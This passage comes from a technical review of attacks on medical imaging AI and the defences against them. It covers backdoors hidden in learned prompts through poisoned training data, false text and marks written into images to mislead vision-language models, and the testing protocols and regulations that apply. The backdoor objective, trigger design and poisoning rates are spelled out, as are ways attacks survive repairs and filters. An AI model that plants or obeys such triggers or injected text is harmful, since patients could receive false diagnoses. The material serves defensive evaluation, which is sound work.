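Learned prompts carry a separate risk. To adapt a contrastive encoder to a new task, a developer can replace the hand-written part of each caption with vectors learned during training. The caption for class i becomes [p; y_i], where p is the learned prompt and y_i is the class name. The image and text encoders stay unchanged, so a few dozen labelled images per class can be enough.

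Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, showed that someone who trains such a prompt can hide a backdoor in it. The model then works normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a trigger. Their trigger combines faint noise δ, limited to eight grey steps per pixel, with a small symbol in the corner. Training adjusts the prompt and the noise together to minimise

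Σ_clean L(f(x; p), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f(x′; p), t)

where x′ is the image with the trigger added, t is the attacker's chosen class and L is the loss. The first sum preserves accuracy on normal images, and the second teaches the model to respond to the trigger.

The attacker needs the pretrained model, some labelled images and control of part of the data that trains the prompt. One realistic route is through a service company that takes a few labelled images from a hospital and returns a tuned prompt. The attacker must also be able to add the trigger to a patient's image later. This attack requires more access than a typographic attack, but it never changes the model's weights, so checking them against the published version would not reveal it.

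In one experiment, poisoning eight of 288 images was enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. The reported poisoning rate is 5%, but eight of 288 is 2.8%. In a test on colon tissue, the symbol and noise together succeeded 99.9% of the time, the noise alone 93.7% and the symbol alone 82.8%. A printed symbol might therefore work as a trigger, although the researchers added theirs digitally.

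*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reproduced the attack and tested a repair. The repair trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing its text vectors away from those of the suspect prompt. The "triggered" columns show how often an image with the trigger received the attacker's chosen answer, excluding images for which that answer was correct.

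| Model and images | Accuracy on clean images, honest prompt | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored prompt | Triggered, before repair | Triggered, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 82% | 81% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 59% | 47% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BiomedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 84% | 84% | 100% | 54.4% |
| PLIP, colon tissue | 91% | 88% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| QuiltNet, colon tissue | 90% | 89% | 95.5% | 66.6% |

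Ordinary accuracy tests would miss most of these backdoors. The exception is MedCLIP on MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy on clean images fell by 11 percentage points, so the attack does not always preserve normal performance.

The repair cut the attack's success rate to 5.1% in the best of 12 settings, but left it between 19% and 67% in the other 11. One likely reason is that the attacker computed the noise for encoders that the repair does not change, so the noise can still act as an ordinary pixel perturbation. Khan and colleagues did not test attackers who plan for the repair.

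A backdoored prompt can also work in a different model. Prompts and triggers from MedCLIP remained almost fully effective in BiomedCLIP, but those from BiomedCLIP were much weaker in MedCLIP. A hospital should therefore treat a downloaded prompt as untrusted software, even if its developer made it for another model. All these experiments used encoders that choose from a list of classes, not VLMs that write reports.

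### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "measured sensitivity" means that outputs changed with the input in a controlled test that was not designed to achieve an attacker's goal. "Demonstrated attack" means that researchers achieved such a goal in a laboratory. "Conjecture" means that the claim rests on reasoning or isolated examples.

| Claim | Grade | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks change the answers of contrastive encoders and VLMs | Measured sensitivity | The gain on lung nodules could be chance |
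| A false arrow, circle or box makes a medical VLM give a false diagnosis | Conjecture | A few illustrated errors, without rates or controls |
| Ordinary differences between hand-drawn boxes change medical outlines | Measured sensitivity | Crowd workers drew the boxes |
| A plausible box chosen to do harm spoils a medical outline | Demonstrated attack | Needs the model's weights and control of the coordinates |
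| Pixel noise makes SAM fail whatever the prompt | Demonstrated attack | Evidence for medical images is lacking |
| A learned prompt hides a backdoor in a medical encoder | Demonstrated attack | Needs control of the prompt's training and of later images |

These grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The false arrow has the weakest evidence but needs the least access, because an attacker can draw one with a pen. A vendor could settle much of the uncertainty by moving the marks on a few hundred images whose diagnoses are already known.

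## Choosing defences against false text and marks

Telling a VLM to ignore false text mostly failed, and so did asking a second copy of the model to supervise the first. The other options are to protect the image file, remove the text, change the model, compare its answer with another answer, or rely on a radiologist to catch the error. These defences apply in roughly that order as an image moves from the scanner to the report.

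### Encrypting transfers and signing images

TLS, the encryption that protects web pages, also works for DICOM. The DICOM standard has described how to use it since 2000, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020). Machines can prove their identities with certificates, and the receiver can detect any change to the data in transit. Mirsky and colleagues hid a small computer beside a CT scanner's workstation to read and alter scans, which TLS, used properly, would have prevented. A scanner that cannot use TLS can send its images to a gateway that forwards them over an encrypted connection. The cable between the scanner and the gateway stays unprotected, so it should be short and in a locked space.

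The main burden is issuing and renewing certificates for every machine. Staff also need to inspect the traffic to confirm it is encrypted, because one supposedly encrypted connection in Mirsky and colleagues' test carried readable data.

Encryption protects an image only while it is being sent. A digital signature can also reveal changes made after the image reaches the PACS. To sign an image, the scanner runs the pixels and some header fields through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. It then encrypts the string with a private key and stores the result in the header. The AI server recomputes the string and uses the scanner's public key to check that it matches the signed one. Changing a single pixel by one grey level makes the check fail. DICOM (2024) describes this as a lifetime check that nobody has altered the pixels since the file was created.

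The signature must cover the pixels, any overlays and several identification numbers. It does not have to cover the patient's age or the study description, which some software copies into a VLM's prompt, although a manufacturer may choose to include them. Reports can also be signed, but if a clerk attaches a report to the wrong patient's file, its signature will still be valid.

A radiographer or doctor can add a second signature when approving an image. According to DICOM (2026), this lets others check that the pixels are the ones that person saw.

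Neither signature can reveal a change made before signing, such as a sticker in view of the camera or text that malware on the workstation inserts before the software computes the hash. A person approving the image would probably notice large lettering but could miss faint lettering, and the valid signature might then make staff trust the altered image more.

An attacker can also delete the signature. Eichelberg and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that where both signed and unsigned images are in use, a tampered image without a signature would not stand out. The AI server therefore has to refuse unsigned images from any device that normally signs them. Most scanners could not sign images at the time. Eichelberg and colleagues describe an add-on computer that signs images as they leave the scanner, but it cannot detect changes the scanner's workstation has already made.

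Routine handling can also invalidate a signature, for instance when a system stores a number in a different format. Under one profile (set of rules) in the DICOM standard, a system that forwards an image must remove any signatures that may have become invalid and sign the parts it verified on arrival. The AI server then has to trust that system, and an intruder who controls it could sign altered images. A stricter profile forbids systems to change or remove anything when they forward an image.

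The cryptography is also out of date. DICOM requires verifying software to accept MD5 and SHA-1, hash functions for which researchers have produced different files with identical hashes. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes newer algorithms. It also reports that most certificate authorities no longer support the certificate format the standard specifies. A hospital buying signing software now should ask whether the vendor will support the updated standard.

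A watermark hidden in the pixels is harder to remove than a signature, but it slightly degrades the image. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a network trained on images with and without watermarks might learn to detect the watermark instead of disease, much as melanoma classifiers learned to rely on surgical ink.

### Finding and masking text

Software can cover a misleading label before the model receives the image, even if the label was already there when the scanner signed the image. Most tools for finding burned-in text were developed for privacy, to delete names, dates and patient numbers before a hospital shares its images. Such a tool can remove all of these details and still leave a false diagnosis in place, because a diagnosis does not identify anyone.

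In *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models*, Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025) tested a process in which a detection network finds areas of text, a second program reads them, and a VLM decides which words identify the patient. One test set had 1,000 radiology images with synthetic text in varied fonts, sizes and contrasts. The other had 550 images on which an ordinary DICOM viewer had printed header data. For the reading step, they compared EasyOCR, a conventional text-recognition program, with the VLM itself. The table gives recall, the share of identifiers that the process located and recognised as identifying.

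| VLM | Varied text, EasyOCR reads | Varied text, VLM reads | Viewer text, EasyOCR reads | Viewer text, VLM reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.3% | 95.3% | 85.8% | 84.3% |

The second set contains 1,428 identifiers, so the best result missed about 17 of them and the worst about 224. Some of these errors came from the reading and classifying steps. GPT-4o and Gemini misread digits when the piece of the image containing the text was under 12 pixels, which could make a date look like a serial number. Qwen had trouble telling patient numbers from study numbers.

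A defence that masks all text needs only the first step, text detection. An identifier counted as found only if its position was right, so the detection network must have located at least 98.8% of identifiers in each set. Dropping the other steps would save time, since GPT-4o took up to 18 seconds per image. It would also avoid passing an attacker's words to another VLM, which might follow them.

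An attacker's text may be harder to find, especially if it is faint. Paul and colleagues added faint false diagnoses to skin photographs and ran a text detector on them at full resolution, set to flag 5% of clean images. It missed 17% of the altered ones. A detector that flags any text would flag nearly every X-ray because of the side markers.

People checking images by hand can also miss faint text, such as dates on chest X-rays, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Software cannot rely on the header field that is supposed to state whether an image contains burned-in text, because *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that the field was routinely inaccurate. The researchers also judged Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program, too unreliable to use unchecked, so they looked at every image and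 masked 97 by hand.

There is little evidence of how well de-identification tools handle burned-in identifiers in routine hospital images. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), the organisers' report on a 2024 competition for these tools, states that too few of the competition's images had burned-in identifiers to judge performance. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), by a team that validated its software in the competition, describes burned-in identifiers as the most pressing unsolved problem and asks for a larger set of real examples. Older tools did not clearly solve this problem. *A Two-Stage De-Identification Process for Privacy-Preserving Medical Image Analysis* lists one with 94.85% recall and up to 4% false positives, and another that was 89.02% accurate on ultrasound images.

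### What masking and cropping can remove

Burned-in text often contains facts that the reader needs. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* states that this text usually gives the image's orientation, the patient's position or the time of capture. Entries in the 2024 competition sometimes removed too much. One deleted "SEMI-UPRIGHT" from an X-ray, but the reader needs to know the patient's position because fluid in the chest spreads differently when a patient leans back. In another example, the software altered the anatomy.

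Masking a side marker could stop a model from recognising a mirrored image, and masking measurements on an ultrasound image could hide the size of a lesion. The software should therefore mask only the copy that goes to the model and leave the original for the radiologist. It should verify the signature before masking, because masking changes the pixels and invalidates the signature.

Masking can be selective. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) describes an older method that blanks fixed areas chosen by scanner model and image size. This works for text that a machine always prints in the same place, but an attacker can write elsewhere. Software could instead keep only words on a short approved list, such as "L", "R" and "portable", and cover any other text it finds. An attacker could still add the wrong side marker, but the software would cover an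 added diagnosis if it could find and read it.

A model may also depend on the text that the software removes. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a model trained to recognise frontal X-rays from images with text did significantly worse once researchers removed the text. Models trained on images without text did well whether the researchers covered the text with boxes or replaced it with matching background. A vendor that adds masking to a finished product should therefore retest the product's accuracy and may have to retrain the model.

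For pathology, the tool in *De-Identification of Medical Imaging Data* (2024) blanks the separate label image that slide scanners store in the file. It can also blank the left side of the overview image, where the label often appears again. Neither step would remove handwriting beside or across the tissue. In ordinary scans, the tool covers all the text it finds, and the journal version, *De-identification of medical imaging data*, warns that this can remove useful information.

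Cropping to the tissue removes text in the margin even if nobody has detected it, but text on the lesion remains and fills more of the cropped image. Paul and colleagues describe both effects and treat the protection as accidental. Cropping also worked well on surgical ink in the 2019 melanoma test, but it can cut off side markers or nearby anatomy.

The easiest precaution against arrows and circles is to send the model the original DICOM file instead of a screenshot, with the PACS set to leave out its annotation layer. This does not remove marks that are already part of the image's pixels.

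### Disabling the parts of an encoder that respond to text

Adversarial training retrains a model to be less sensitive to pixel noise. *Dyslexify* describes a way to make CLIP-style contrastive encoders less sensitive to written words without retraining them.

CLIP's image encoder has a summary token alongside its image patches, and its final value becomes the image's vector. In each layer, several attention heads, each a copy of the attention calculation with its own weights, add information to this token. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the token after each layer to predict either the object in a photograph or a word added to the photograph. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, but accuracy for the word jumped in the second half of the network, which suggested that a few heads there caused the jump.

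To find them, the researchers added text to a known strip at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head:

T = Σ_x [ Σ_(j in text) a_j(x) / Σ_j a_j(x) ]

Here a_j(x) is the head's attention weight on patch j of photograph x when it updates the summary token. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to the picture that falls on the text. The researchers then chose which heads to disable.

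1. Rank the heads by T, highest first.
2. Try setting the next head's contribution to the summary token to zero.
3. If accuracy on images with false text does not improve, restore the head and skip it.
4. If accuracy improves, leave the head disabled, unless accuracy on clean images would fall by one percentage point or more from its original level. In that case, restore the head and stop.
5. Continue down the list, but also stop after ten skipped heads in a row.

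In one medium-sized version of CLIP, this disabled 29 of 288 heads. The researchers also applied the method to WhyLesionCLIP, an encoder for skin lesions built on the same version of CLIP. The table shows WhyLesionCLIP's accuracy on four collections of skin images.

| Collection | Clean, original | Clean, heads disabled | False text, original | False text, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
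| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The paper reports that false text lowered accuracy by up to 22.1 percentage points (written as "22.1%"), although its figures for ISIC2019 imply 22.6. Disabling the heads recovered at most 19.3 points, on the Melanoma collection. On HAM10k, it raised accuracy on clean and altered images by almost the same amount, so the harm from false text hardly changed, falling from 16.2 points to 15.8. The researchers chose the heads using ISIC2019, which shares sources with BCN20k and HAM10k, so the results may not carry over to photographs from a new clinic.

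Choosing the heads for the medium-sized CLIP took about six and a half hours on one data-centre graphics processor, and the altered model runs no slower than the original. The vendor has to make the change because it requires access to the model's internals. The general CLIP models lost 8 to 30 percentage points on a word-recognition test after the change, so the method is unsuitable for software that needs to read side markers or scanned documents.

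The method may give VLMs little protection. It keeps text out of the summary token, but many VLMs also use the individual patches, which still contain the text. The method is also unlikely to stop a classifier from using ink or rulers as a shortcut, because a mark doesn't have to be readable to serve as one.

The researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. They consider such a test infeasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to adjust written text. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work, so a vendor should test the defence against this kind of search.

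Masking worked better than disabling heads in the paper's own comparison, which used everyday photographs with added words. Detecting the text and blurring it raised the medium-sized CLIP's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, while disabling heads raised it to 72.2%. Blurring also did better for the other four sizes of CLIP. But it has to run on every image and works only on text that the detector finds. Disabling heads could add protection against faint lettering that a detector misses, but the comparison did not test that.

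### Comparing two answers about the same image

Software can also compare two answers and flag the image if they differ. In the experimental skin-cancer system, these are the majority diagnosis among the five past cases that BiomedCLIP retrieves and the VLM's final answer. Paul and colleagues tested the comparison on 344 photographs with two VLMs, adding faint text to each lesion to contradict its true diagnosis.

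The system had to choose between cancer and no cancer. If the lesion is cancer, "no cancer" is the only wrong answer available, so two wrong answers must agree. The comparison can therefore detect an error only when exactly one answer is wrong. Its recall, the share of images with at least one wrong answer that it flags, is

recall = (p_R + p_V) / (p_R + p_V + p_B)

where p_R is the share of images on which only the retrieval answer is wrong, p_V the share on which only the VLM is wrong, and p_B the share on which both are wrong.

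Recall fell from 0.57 to 0.29 when the software cropped the photograph to the lesion before retrieving similar cases. When BiomedCLIP received the whole photograph, only the VLM was wrong on 38% of images, only the retrieval answer on about 8%, and both on 35%, giving a recall of 46/81. When it received the cropped photograph, exactly one was wrong on about 22% of images and both on 55%.

Cropping kept the false text large enough for BiomedCLIP to read (9.1 pixels high instead of 2.6 in the researchers' example). The legible text led BiomedCLIP to retrieve cases with the wrong diagnosis, which the VLM then received as evidence. When the researchers withheld these cases, the share of images on which both answers were wrong fell from 55% to 38%.

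An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this weakness, because the average of sensitivity and specificity on clean photographs was similar with cropping first (77.2%) and without it (76.6%). The effect also appeared on 309 photographs from an Argentinian collection, where both answers were wrong on 49% of images with cropping first and 31% without it.

The researchers then built a stronger check that also flagged images with unusual visual statistics. For each flagged image, the system queried the VLM again without the retrieved cases, and gave no answer if the VLM's replies were inconsistent. The researchers measured how often the VLM gave the same wrong answer in at least four of five attempts. With whole-image retrieval, the check reduced this rate from 38% of all images to 16% of those the system still answered, and 18% of images went unanswered. When the system cropped images first,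 the rate fell only from 44% to 40%, and 12% of images went unanswered.

The check flagged 7% to 8% of clean images, but the system was wrong on roughly 23% of them, so the check must have missed most ordinary errors as well. Agreement between two components that read the same image is weak evidence that either is right.

A text detector does not depend on the two answers disagreeing, and with cropping first, it caught 87% of cases where both were wrong. Paul and colleagues also suggest comparing specific diagnoses, since two wrong answers can differ when there are six to choose from. They did not test this, and text that names one diagnosis might still push both answers towards it. Evidence from outside the image, such as an earlier human reading, would be more independent, but they did not test that either.

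### Relying on a radiologist to catch the error

A radiologist may notice a label that contradicts the anatomy or a tumour that the software missed. But people tend to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias in the field.

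In one study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
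|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures show that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled. They do not measure how often real software misleads them, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. Radiologists might trust a product that has been right for months even more than they trusted the suggestions after ten correct ones, which would help an attacker who alters only a few images.

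Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted radiographs before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Giving their own answer first may have protected them from the AI's errors, but the images and readers also differed from those in the mammography experiment.

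Warnings may not stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians did so even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a pathology experiment, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers into errors on difficult cases. The review found no comparable experiment in ultrasound.

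An AI result can also make a reader more confident without prompting another look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, notes that some readers instead reject an algorithm's advice out of aversion to it, so frequent warnings could make a good product less useful.

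A hospital can make human review more independent by asking radiologists to record a finding before they see the software's answer, then sending disagreements to a second reader. This takes time and loses much of the benefit of software that drafts reports. It would still not catch a convincingly rewritten scan, and it offers no protection if the software removes scans it labels normal from the queue before anyone reads them. Even if a false "normal" result only moves a scan down the queue, it could delay urgent treatment.

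## Testing a system before it is used

Published experiments cannot show how a hospital's own installation will behave, because the surrounding software may shrink the image, crop it, cover text or add records to the prompt. A useful test feeds in altered images at the point where real ones enter the system and checks the result the doctor would see. It should run on a separate copy of the system so that no altered image gets into a patient's record.

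### Following an image through the software

Testers should send DICOM files through the same routing rules, masking tools and cropping steps that the hospital will use, and save the exact image that reaches the model. If the vendor runs the model in the cloud and will not release that image, it should at least disclose the input size and the cropping rule.

Where the test material enters the system affects which defences the test covers. If the AI server checks digital signatures, it should refuse files that the testers altered after signing, so the model never receives the test labels. Testers therefore also need some altered files with valid signatures and, for pathology, some real slides with handwriting on the glass.

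### Versions of each image

Each test image needs several versions that differ in one respect at a time.

| Version | Compare with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, submitted again | Its first run | How much answers vary by chance |
| Neutral text | Clean image | The effect of adding lettering of any kind |
| True label | Neutral text | How far the model relies on text that happens to be right |
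| False label | Neutral text | The effect of the false meaning |
| Order to report the false diagnosis (VLMs) | False label | The extra effect of an instruction |
| False arrow or circle | The same mark in the correct place | The effect of pointing to the wrong region |
| Mild blur or compression | Clean image | General sensitivity to poor images |
| Computed pixel noise | Random noise of the same strength | The effect of designing the noise to fool a model |

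The neutral text should match the false label in length, size, position and contrast. Suppose a system raises 10 false alarms on 100 clean images of healthy patients, 14 when the images carry neutral text, and 52 when they carry the name of a disease. The lettering accounts for four extra false alarms and its meaning for another 38. Without the neutral version, the testers would attribute all 42 extra false alarms to the meaning.

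Tests must include false labels in both directions, with "healthy" text on images of disease and "disease" text on healthy images. A healthy image has no correct place for an arrow, so testers should compare the system's output on a healthy image with a false arrow to its output on the same image without one.

If a vendor won't share the model's weights for the pixel-noise test, the vendor can run the test itself or the testers can use a transfer attack. Testers also need separate true, false and neutral versions of any text supplied with the image, such as an earlier report.

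### Ordinary image faults as a baseline

A text filter will not fix a model that fails on slightly blurred images. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of weakness, without any attacker, in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*. They took 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 OCT images (cross-sections of the retina), half of them showing disease. They then added noise, motion streaks or uneven brightness, or rotated or cropped the images. Weak distortions left the images readable, but strong ones made them impossible for anyone to diagnose.

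The table gives averages across the models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma. Guessing would score 50%.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Relative change with weak faults | Unreadable images that the models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Some individual results were much worse. Weak random noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%. If testers had seen the same drop with computed noise of similar strength, they could not have attributed any of it to the attack, so the protocol needs a random-noise version.

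Faults can also improve a score. Light cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on brain MRI by 13.3%, to 73.9%, probably because it removed empty background. A test that compared a clean whole image with a labelled, cropped one could therefore understate the label's harm, because the benefit of cropping would offset some of it. Both versions should go through the same processing.

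Cheng and colleagues' results also give a good reason to report false alarms and misses separately. Llama 3.2 11B labelled most images diseased, and MedGemma labelled most of them normal. Counting only misses would have made Llama look excellent, and counting only false alarms would have done the same for MedGemma.

These figures indicate the size of the problem but do not set a standard for other systems. The researchers chose the weak and strong settings without defining them by a measured difference from the original. In the X-ray set, the normal and pneumonia images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 images came from other collections, so a model might have distinguished some of them by age or source.

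### Text height at the model's input

Testers can work out how large the lettering will be when it reaches the model:

height at input = height in file × (model's input height / height of the region that the software keeps)

Suppose an X-ray is 2,240 pixels high and the added letters are 40 pixels high. Scaling the image to fit a model's 224-pixel input shrinks the letters to 4 pixels. If the software first crops the image to half its height, the letters end up 8 pixels high, which is within the 6-to-10-pixel range where the encoder in the skin-cancer experiment became sensitive to text.

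A sensible test uses several letter heights on both sides of that range, such as 4, 8, 12 and 20 pixels. Testers should check these heights against the saved input image, because software may also add borders or sharpen edges. They should record the contrast in that image too, since converting a 12-bit scan to 8 bits can strengthen faint lettering or erase it.

### Repeated runs

If a false label misleads a VLM in 20% of runs on one image, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem. Three independent runs have a 49% chance, and five have a 67% chance.

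The testers should decide in advance how to combine the results of repeated runs on the same image. If an attacker can keep trying, it makes sense to count an image as a failure when any run fails. The average over all runs better describes a system that reads each image once. The testers must apply the same rule to the clean images, because counting an image as a failure after a single failed run will raise the failure count there too.

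### How many patients a test needs

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent patients all pass is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients tested, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
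| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When a system passes every case in a large test of n patients, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. The oncology experiment with injected instructions used 18 images, which was enough to show that the attack worked, but a product that passed all 18 could still fail on about one patient in seven. A single failure among 300 patients raises the upper bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

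The bound requires 300 patients for each claim. A hospital that wants to rule out a 1% rate of hidden lesions and a 1% rate of false alarms needs 300 patients with disease and 300 without. Patients with disease count only if the model finds their lesion on the clean image, so if it does this for 80% of them, the hospital has to start with 375.

Several images from one patient do not count as several patients. If a label misleads the model on one slice of a CT scan, it will probably mislead it on the next slice too. Statisticians estimate the loss of information as

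effective number = number of images / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly results from the same patient agree. With 300 images from 60 patients and ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 300/3, or 100, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 1%. A simpler and more cautious method is to give each patient one result, which leaves 60 results and a bound of 4.9%. Public collections often make this impossible. The MRI and OCT collections that Cheng and colleagues used contain several images from each scan, so error margins that treat every image as independent may be too narrow.

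An upper bound of 1% applies only to labels with the wording, size and position that the testers used, and to patients like those in the test. An attacker may search for the most harmful label, so testers should spend some of their time doing the same. They should then try the most harmful labels they find on images from patients they left out of the search.

### Scoring the answers

Written reports are harder to score than "yes" or "no" answers, and one proposal is to have other language models grade them. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) describe such a scoring framework in *VSF-Med*. They generated more than 30,000 test cases from a public collection of chest X-rays by altering the prompts or the images. The image changes include noise, interference patterns, random arrows and data hidden in the pixels.

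GPT-4o-mini and a Claude model then graded each answer from 0 (no impact) to 4 (critical impact) on eight axes:

- prompt injection
- jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safety training
- breach of confidentiality
- misinformation
- denial of service
- persistence of the attack's effects
- bypassing of safety measures
- impact on medical decisions

The eight grades add up to a total between 0 and 32, which determines whether the risk is low, moderate, high or critical.

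The framework covers a wider range of attacks than most experiments, and its code is public. But the total score is a poor basis for choosing which model to buy, because a model with the worst possible grades for prompt injection and medical impact, and zeros for everything else, would score 8, which counts as moderate. The axes also overlap, despite the claim that they are independent. Grades for misinformation and text-based jailbreaking had a correlation of 0.984, so the total may count much the same fault twice.

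Sadanandan and Behzadan report most results as z-scores, which express a change in standard deviations. On average, attacks raised the grades by 0.75 standard deviations for Llama 3.2 11B and 0.32 for GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o was more resistant, but a hospital cannot convert either number into missed lesions. Standardising the grades also hides disagreement about severity, because two judges have identical z-scores even if one always grades two points higher than the other.

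It is unclear how well the two judges agreed. One part of the paper gives correlations above 0.82 on all eight axes, and another gives a range from 0.22 to 0.76. The paper also reports average errors of 3.06 to 6.32 rating points between them, although two grades on a scale from 0 to 4 cannot differ by more than 4. It also labels a total of 23 "high" in the text but "critical" in the table, and gives 0.85 as the minimum similarity for altered images in one place and the maximum in another. The researchers checked some grades by hand but report no systematic comparison with clinicians.

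People can instead sort the answers, as Cheng and colleagues did, into four groups: normal, abnormal, poor image quality, or refusal. A hospital could have two clinicians do this without knowing which version of the image produced each answer, and use a language model only to pick out reports that need a closer look. The sorting rules must also cover answers that contradict themselves. When Cheng and colleagues asked MedGemma to reason step by step about chest X-rays, its reasoning conflicted with its conclusion in 20.4% of answers on unaltered images and 42.7% on images with weak motion streaks.

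### How an unsafe system can pass

A model will seem to resist embedded text perfectly if the text is too small to read when it reaches the model's input. If testers add a false diagnosis that is only 3 pixels high after resizing, they learn little about the model itself. A later update that increases the input resolution or crops more tightly could make the same label effective. Testers can check for this problem by adding a true label of the same size to difficult images. If the label doesn't help the model, the model may not be reading the text at all.

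Refusals can also hide a failure. Suppose a VLM receives 100 images of lesions, each with an instruction written into it. It reports 30 lesions, misses 10 and refuses to answer about the other 60. The vendor could advertise a lesion miss rate of 10%, but the model missed a quarter of the lesions in the images it assessed. An attacker who wanted to stop the model from working has also largely succeeded, because it refused to assess 60 of the 100 images.

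Counting every refusal as an error distorts the results in a different way. Cheng and colleagues did this, and GPT-4o's accuracy on brain MRI rose by 8.9% when they added uneven brightness. They suggest that the model may have answered more questions rather than interpreted the images better. On chest X-rays with motion streaks, GPT-4o found 80.9% of disease when it had to give a one-word answer and 33.1% when it had to reason step by step, a drop they attribute to refusals. Reporting refusals as a separate category for every version of the image avoids both problems.

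A test result can also become out of date without anyone at the hospital noticing. Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during Cheng and colleagues' experiment, so they tested both versions. The older version flagged 82.5% of brain images with severe motion streaks, and the newer one, which had the same product name, flagged 62.9%. A test report should therefore record the exact model version, prompt and processing settings. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes to any of these, and the hospital should rerun a fixed set of test images after each change.

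### What US regulators ask for

The current US guidance for manufacturers is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February. It is not binding and, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), added no new technical requirements to the previous year's version. The law behind it, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is binding. Manufacturers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack must submit a plan for handling security flaws, evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and a list of its software components.

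Several of the recommendations apply to altered images. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter the data on it. It also asks them to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, which would include malware that adds text to every scan. Manufacturers should judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw instead of estimating how often attacks will happen, because past incidents are a poor guide to the likelihood of new ones.

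The FDA recommends testing how a system handles misuse and malformed or unexpected inputs, as well as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It suggests repeating security tests at regular intervals, for example every year. Its testing recommendations do not name typographic attacks or prompt injection. An X-ray with a false diagnosis written on it is a valid file, so a manufacturer could test thousands of malformed files without testing for this attack. A hospital can check whether the testers put words into an image by asking for the penetration test report, which should describe the testers' independence and the test's scope, methods and findings.

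### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The text adopted in 2024 calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. That description covers a false diagnosis planted in an image, although the article doesn't name typographic attacks or prompt injection. A pathologist's honest label falls outside this provision because nobody designed it to mislead, but it may fall under the article's separate requirement for resilience to errors and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings.

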